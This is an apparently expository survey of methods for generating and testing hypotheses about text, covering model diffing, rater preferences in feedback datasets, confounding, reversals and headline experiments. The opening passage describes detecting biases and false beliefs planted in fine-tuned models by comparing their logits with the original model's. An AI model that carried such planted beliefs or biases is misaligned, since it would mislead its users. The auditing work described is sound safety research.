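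Some changes to a model shift its predictions too little to change its answers. At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a score, called a logit, and higher-scoring tokens are more likely to come next. Kocher and colleagues run a model and its fine-tuned version on ordinary web text and subtract the original model's logits from the fine-tuned model's. For each position, they list the tokens whose scores rose most, then find the tokens that appear most often across these lists. A model fine-tuned on false facts about baking may give "cake" a higher score in text about something else, even if it never writes the word there. On models with planted biases, one pass found tokens related to about a third of the biases.

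The result is a list of tokens, so someone still has to turn it into a hypothesis and test it. The method also requires access to the logits, and the two models must share a vocabulary. When Kempf and colleagues tried a related method on the two Gemini versions, it mostly found differences in formatting, such as single versus double dollar signs around equations.

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares two models' internal activations. The researchers take a network trained to describe one model's activations in words and give it the difference between the two models' activations on the same input. This can work only if subtracting activations also subtracts their meanings, so they test that first. The resulting description could reveal a change that never affects an answer, but nobody could confirm such a change by labelling answers.

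### What raters reward

Companies often train chatbots on preference data, in which people choose the better of two answers to a prompt. A hypothesis about what these raters prefer therefore also predicts how training might change a model. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) adapted HypotheSAEs to find such hypotheses.

The researchers subtract the embedding of one answer from the embedding of the other and train an SAE on the differences. The SAE has only 32 features, about four of which are active for any pair. GPT-5 describes each feature after reading five pairs that activate it strongly. Another model uses the description to mark which answer in each of 300 held-out pairs shows the feature more. The researchers keep the description only if these marks correlate significantly with the feature's activations. They use a regression to estimate how much each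 feature changes an answer's chance of winning when length is held constant.

The features alone show which preferences a dataset can measure. If both answers in every pair are equally formal, the votes can't show whether people prefer formality. The votes show which of the measurable differences people care about. The table gives some results from five of the seven datasets.

| Dataset | Property of an answer | Change in win rate (points) | Share of pairs |
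|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena (the current name of Chatbot Arena) | Refuses the request | −31 | 16% |
| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 | 45% |
| HH-RLHF | Goes along with violent or illegal requests | −14 | 9% |
| PRISM | Won't give opinions on controversial topics | −14 | 20% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasises sustainability | −34 | 13% |
| Reddit | Offers anecdotes or encouragement instead of practical guidance | +10 | 18% |

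LMArena's users voted against refusals, often in favour of harmful answers, while the raters for HH-RLHF preferred answers that avoided harmful requests. A company that trains a model on both datasets therefore gives it conflicting examples of how to handle such requests. Hostility to environmentalism is unlikely to explain the votes against answers that mentioned sustainability, because three quarters of the raters described themselves as left-wing or centrist. When the researchers read the examples, they found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to what the user had asked. But a model trained on these votes might learn to avoid the subject even where it is relevant.

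The features predicted votes with an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.77 for a fine-tuned model whose predictions come without explanations. Some raters in Community Alignment also wrote down why they chose an answer. A language model matched 60% of these reasons to the pair's active features. It also matched 33% to randomly chosen inactive features, so some of the 60% is due to coincidence or lenient matching.

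*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) had earlier used prompting to summarise preference data as a list of principles. Movva and colleagues report that their method found more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as the prompting method, which missed the preference against refusals that theirs found in the LMArena data.

To test whether this finding was useful, the researchers used the LMArena votes to train a reward model, which learns to score answers as the raters would. On the safety questions of a standard benchmark, it was right only 8.9% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers then reversed the votes on the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and retrained the model. Its safety score rose to 46.2%, and its other scores barely changed. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because reversing those votes changed what the model learned.

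An average can also hide disagreement between raters. In Community Alignment, answers written in paragraphs usually lost to answers with lists, but the researchers estimate 18% of raters preferred paragraphs. Learning each rater's preference on this one feature from up to 16 conversations improved the AUC for predicting that rater's other votes by about one point.

The regressions don't show that any of these properties caused people to vote as they did. Formatted answers might win because they also tend to be better organised. A reward model trained on the votes can still learn to score formatted answers higher, because formatting predicts the votes.

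## When is a true difference also informative or causal?

A hypothesis can describe a real difference without being informative. For example, "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience" predicts low restaurant ratings well because it nearly restates them, so it doesn't help a restaurant owner decide what to change.

### Descriptions that restate the outcome

Prediction scores can't filter out definitions that restate the outcome, because a closer restatement predicts better. *Interpretable Discriminative Text Representations via Agreement and Label Disentanglement* (Wang, Xu and Yang, 2026) therefore also requires that annotators who see only the written definition agree on which texts it fits, and that the definition not paraphrase the outcome.

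They measure agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two annotators each label 10% of reviews as 1, they will agree on 82% of the reviews by chance. An observed agreement of 90% gives a κ of only 0.44, below the 0.70 the researchers require. They detect paraphrases by checking whether the correlation between a hypothesis's labels and the outcome stays below a limit such as 0.60.

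Their method, LFD, mostly shows the proposer pairs of fairly similar texts with different outcomes. If two reviews both describe a slow evening at a pizzeria and only one has a low rating, the proposer has to find a more specific detail than disappointment. It writes either a word pattern that a program can check or a step-by-step rule for a reader. Two language models from different companies apply each rule separately, and LFD discards the rule if their agreement (κ) is too low. It keeps a remaining rule only if it improves predictions beyond what the earlier rules achieve. A second restatement would add almost nothing and fail this test, but the first could still pass. The researchers switched off the correlation limit in their experiments to see whether the other steps were enough.

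LFD and an earlier method, in which a single model proposes and labels the concepts, had almost the same balanced accuracy over ten classification tasks (0.708 and 0.707). But on four tasks, the earlier method produced at least one concept whose correlation with the outcome was above 0.60, while LFD's highest was 0.59. To decide whether a news story is about sport, the earlier method used "mention of athlete or sports team", which had a correlation of 0.94 with the outcome and a balanced accuracy of 0.972 by itself. LFD's 33 narrower features together reached 0.885. Human raters found LFD's features less similar to the outcome than the earlier method's on all ten tasks.

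The evidence that LFD's definitions are clearer is mixed. On science and technology news, people applying its definitions had an average κ of 0.68, against 0.45 for the earlier method. But LFD's features include word patterns, which are easy to apply. For the five features that required interpretation and had enough human ratings, κ was 0.75 between the two language models and 0.39 between people. LFD also did much worse at detecting sarcasm, with a balanced accuracy of 0.575 against 0.705, probably because sarcasm depends on tone and context.

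A strict limit on correlation could also remove real discoveries. The hypothesis "is a plot summary of a film" describes the "objective" class of the SUBJ dataset very accurately, and researchers learned something important from it about where the sentences came from. Nobody could have inferred that source from the word "objective", whereas disappointment is part of what a low rating means. An analyst can use a high correlation to decide which hypotheses to read closely, but has to judge from their meaning whether they restate the outcome.

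### Two explanations for the same difference

In D5, women's accounts of happy moments mentioned family more often than men's, perhaps only because women mention people of every kind more often. Suppose, for example, that 56% of women's accounts and 40% of men's mention another person, and that half of those accounts in each group mention family. Family then appears in 28% of women's accounts and 20% of men's, which would account for the whole validity of 0.08 found in D5. In that case, the habit of writing about people would confound the comparison, because it is related both to the writer's sex and to mentions of family.

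To check this explanation, an analyst could label which accounts mention another person and look only at those. In the example, half of those accounts mention family, for both women and men. If women instead wrote more about family but no more about anyone else, 28 of every 48 such accounts by women, or 58%, would mention family. Even that would describe what women write, which may differ from what makes them happy. Zhong and colleagues suggest having a language model propose rival explanations like this one for the analyst to test.

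### When a difference reverses between groups

An overall comparison can also hide a difference. Suppose each airline has 400 reviews, half about short flights and half about long ones. The subsidiary charges for bags on short flights, and the main airline charges for choosing a seat on long flights.

| Flights | Subsidiary reviews mentioning a fee | Main airline reviews mentioning a fee | Validity |
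|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 60 of 200 (30%) | 20 of 200 (10%) | 0.20 |
| Long | 20 of 200 (10%) | 60 of 200 (30%) | −0.20 |
| All | 80 of 400 (20%) | 80 of 400 (20%) | 0 |

Both differences are far too large to be due to chance (*z* is about 5), but an analyst who looks only at the last row will discard the hypothesis. A similar problem arises with the phrase "I ask unanimous consent", which predicted that a congressional speaker was a Republican. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* reports that the phrase is associated with whichever party has the majority, so its effect reverses between sessions with different majorities. It still looked like a good predictor overall because the dataset had uneven numbers of speeches from Republican-majority and Democratic-majority sessions.

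Xu and colleagues handle reversals by adding interactions to the lasso, which let a feature's weight differ between groups. For the table above, an ordinary logistic regression gives fee mentions a weight of zero. With an interaction, it becomes

log-odds that the review is about the subsidiary = 0.25 − 1.35 × fee − 0.50 × short + 2.70 × fee × short

where "fee" is 1 if the review mentions a fee and "short" is 1 for a short flight. On a long flight, mentioning a fee lowers the log-odds by 1.35. On a short flight, it changes them by −1.35 + 2.70, an increase of 1.35. The drawback is that each grouping adds as many new columns as there are features, and if a group is rare, its columns are almost entirely zeros.

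Demeaning, which subtracts each group's average from the feature and the outcome, removes differences that come only from the mix of groups. Suppose fees appear in 30% of short-flight reviews and 10% of long-flight reviews for both airlines, but short flights make up 80% of the subsidiary's reviews and 20% of the main airline's. Fees then appear in 26% of the subsidiary's reviews and 14% of the main airline's, although the airlines don't differ on either kind of flight. Subtracting 0.30 from every short-flight label and 0.10 from every long-flight label gives both airlines an average of zero. Demeaning doesn't help with the reversal in the table, because 0.20 and −0.20 still cancel.

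They combine demeaning with reweighting, which gives small groups more influence. Suppose the airlines differ by 0.20 on long flights and not at all on short ones, and long flights are a tenth of each airline's reviews. The average difference within groups is then 0.02. Giving long and short flights equal weight raises it to 0.10. Reweighting also amplifies chance differences on long flights, so using it with very small groups is risky.

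When the relevant texts were rarest, demeaning and reweighting each contributed about half of the improvement in F1 over the ordinary lasso. Xu and colleagues also tried telling a language model which group each text belonged to, but this didn't help consistently, even with a newer model.

On real data, demeaning and reweighting changed only a few hypotheses. For maths lessons, the outcome was how well teachers dealt with pupils' errors, and the researchers adjusted for how much of a lesson was spent managing behaviour. Seven of the ten hypotheses matched those from the ordinary lasso. Two of the lasso's other three were about classroom management. The adjusted method's new hypotheses included that better teachers had pupils explain concepts to each other and that they followed up with individuals. Its third new hypothesis was about long discussions of units of weight, which were almost equally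 common with better and worse teachers. The experts rated the new hypotheses 3.00 out of 5 for helpfulness on average, compared with 2.33 for those they replaced. For congressional speeches, eight of the ten hypotheses matched, and three of those eight were still about procedure.

Xu and colleagues caution that these adjustments don't make a hypothesis causal, because an unrecorded factor may still explain the difference. Experiments can rule out such factors by assigning texts to readers at random.

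### What a headline test can establish

The headline data behind several of these hypotheses came from randomised experiments by the website Upworthy. According to *LOLA* (2024), editors chose several promising headlines or images for an article and tested them on readers. The full dataset has 32,487 tests, and the headline tests compared an average of 4.4 headlines per article. Gligorić, Lifchits and colleagues (2023) note that comparing headlines for the same article controls for factors that could distort the results. For instance, a headline can't do better just because its article has a more popular subject.

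But random assignment identifies only the effect of the whole headline. Suppose "You won't believe what this town just opened" gets more clicks than "Town opens new library". The first headline caused the extra clicks, but it expresses surprise, addresses the reader and conceals what opened. Any of these could be the reason. Egami and colleagues describe the general problem that researchers can randomise texts but usually want the effect of a property they can't manipulate directly.

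More tests don't solve this if the properties tend to occur together. Suppose concealing the main fact raises clicks by 20% and expressing surprise has no effect. If 70% of headlines that express surprise also conceal the fact, compared with 30% of the others, those expressing surprise will get 7.5% more clicks on average. A regression can separate the effects of the two properties if the researchers have labelled both, but they may not have thought of concealment.

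Headline experiments are still much better evidence than ordinary correlations. *Correlational estimates of language effects are biased and directionally unpredictable* compared experimental and correlational estimates of the effects of 50 properties of language, using 7,797 Upworthy experiments and 153,787 experiments from 398 news outlets. The two estimates had opposite signs 20% to 50% of the time. Some of these effects may be close to zero, where the sign is partly chance. But the correlations understated effects in one dataset and overstated them in the other, so researchers couldn't have applied a simple correction.

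Batista and Ross (2024), in *Words That Work*, generated hypotheses from Upworthy's headline tests, then checked some of them on 1,600 other headline tests and more than 5,000 social media posts. Describing physical reactions increased engagement, and focusing on positive human behaviour decreased it. Mentioning multimedia, such as videos, increased engagement in one dataset and decreased it in the other. These checks help show whether the patterns hold in new data, but the headlines could still have differed in other ways that affected engagement.

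### Testing one property at a time

*The Confounder Trap* (2026) distinguishes the effect of documents that have a property from the effect of the property itself. Researchers can estimate the first by randomly assigning people to read existing documents with or without the property. The ideal experiment for the second changes only the property.

Sometimes one feature of a text can be changed almost on its own. When Zhong and colleagues removed the links from their own messages to test a spam classifier, little else changed. Surprise is harder to add or remove without changing anything else, and *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) warns that changing one feature of a text can also change its topic and meaning.

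An experiment on surprise would need two versions of each headline that differ in surprise but reveal the same facts and have about the same length and tone. Annotators who don't know the purpose should confirm that only surprise changed. The experiment would need many articles, since any one rewrite may introduce an accidental difference. If surprise raised the click rate from 1.5% to 1.8%, it would also need about 28,000 readers per version for an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

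To study several properties together, researchers can write a headline for every combination of them. Two properties require four headlines per article, and five require 32. The effect of surprise is its average effect across all combinations of the other properties. Egami and colleagues use this kind of average, which comes from survey experiments. The average depends on which combinations the researchers include, because surprise may work well in a headline that conceals the facts and badly in one that reveals them.

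A language model can produce the rewrites. *Causal Effect Estimation with Latent Textual Treatments* (2026) steers generated texts towards or away from a property so that researchers can show them to respondents. Steering also changes other things about the texts, so the paper adjusts for their embeddings. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* notes, when discussing earlier work, that such an adjustment can fail if the embedding reveals whether a text has the property. The adjustment compares texts that have similar embeddings but differ in the property, and there may then be no such texts.

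Few researchers have tested generated hypotheses in an experiment. *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation* describes what it calls the first A/B test of hypotheses from a language model, run with a large consumer brand. The hypotheses were about what makes people sign up through a form, and the test found a 344% increase in sign-ups (p < 10⁻⁶). This is strong evidence that the hypotheses led to a change that worked, but it shows that a particular property caused the increase only if the two versions differed in nothing else. The increase could also be small in absolute terms, since a rise from 0.5% to 2.2% of visitors would be about 344%.

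### Who decides whether a hypothesis is new or useful?

Besides relevance, Zhong and colleagues rated hypotheses from 0 to 2 for novelty and significance. Novelty meant how hard it would be to think of the hypothesis, for example within five minutes, without seeing the data. For negative airline reviews, "contain more negative language" scores 0, "complain about the crew members" scores 1, and "mention a language barrier with the crew members" scores 2. Significance meant how much the user would benefit from learning the hypothesis. For example, a retailer can act on "says the wrench is missing" but not on a general complaint that the product is bad.

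Giving the proposer a goal raised the average novelty rating from 0.97 to 1.24 and the average significance rating from 1.05 to 1.56. The three raters agreed less about novelty (κ = 0.37) than about significance (0.46) or relevance (0.56). They had helped write the paper and were not experts in most of the subjects. They rated each hypothesis as if it were true, so an implausible one could score well. An analyst who selects for novelty needs stronger evidence of validity, because surprising hypotheses are more often false.

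Experts can judge whether a hypothesis is new to their field. For *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, professors reviewed 25 generated hypotheses about persuasion in online discussions. They rated 88% as moderately or strongly novel and 70% as worth pursuing. These figures would be easier to interpret if the professors had also rated hypotheses written by people, without knowing which were which.

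Another option is to compare hypotheses with a list of what researchers already measure. Dell and Rambachan (2026), in *Discovery and Hypothesis Generation with Unstructured Data*, applied an SAE to 2,951 survey answers about inflation that other researchers had coded by hand. The 20 resulting hypotheses recovered 51% of the predictive information that 479 hand-coded features added to standard survey variables. Several hypotheses, including one about blaming President Biden by a nickname, predicted people's inflation expectations without closely matching any hand-coded feature. This comparison measures novelty relative to one list, and someone still has to decide whether the new hypotheses matter.

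Hypotheses that predict more of an outcome aren't necessarily more novel. Dell and Rambachan describe a study of child protection cases in which five themes captured about 84% of the predictive signal in investigators' notes. The themes included confirmed injuries and evidence of adequate care, which anyone would expect to affect whether investigators open a case. Ludwig and Mullainathan (2024) looked for features of mug shots that predict whether a judge will jail a defendant before trial. Well-groomed defendants were jailed less often, with a gap of 5.5 percentage points between the best- and worst-groomed quarters. Grooming, a second new feature and all previously known facial features together explained only 27% of the variation in their model's predictions, but the two new features were unfamiliar to researchers and practitioners. The child protection study was still useful because it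 found that the best investigators recorded evidence of adequate care more often, which suggests a training programme to test.

### Several descriptions of one difference

Even a novel hypothesis may not be the only good description of a difference. Dell and Rambachan point out that people and language models can name different hypotheses after reading the same examples, because they notice different things. A direction in an embedding can also combine several concepts, so the proposer has to choose which one to name.

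If two hypotheses hold for nearly the same texts, an analyst needs texts that fit only one of them to tell which is better. Suppose "mentions a fee" and "mentions a bag" both separate the airlines' reviews because most of the fees are for bags. Reviews that mention a fee for choosing a seat fit only the first hypothesis, and reviews about lost luggage fit only the second. If the subsidiary is overrepresented among the seat-fee reviews but not among the lost-luggage reviews, "mentions a fee" is the better description.

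Two findings from Upworthy's headline data may overlap. Movva and colleagues found that headlines mentioning surprise or shock got more clicks, and Batista and Ross found an effect of describing physical reactions. A headline that says someone's jaw dropped fits both descriptions. Researchers could separate the two by testing headlines about an unexpected result that nobody visibly reacts to, and headlines about people shivering in cold weather, which describe a physical reaction without surprise.
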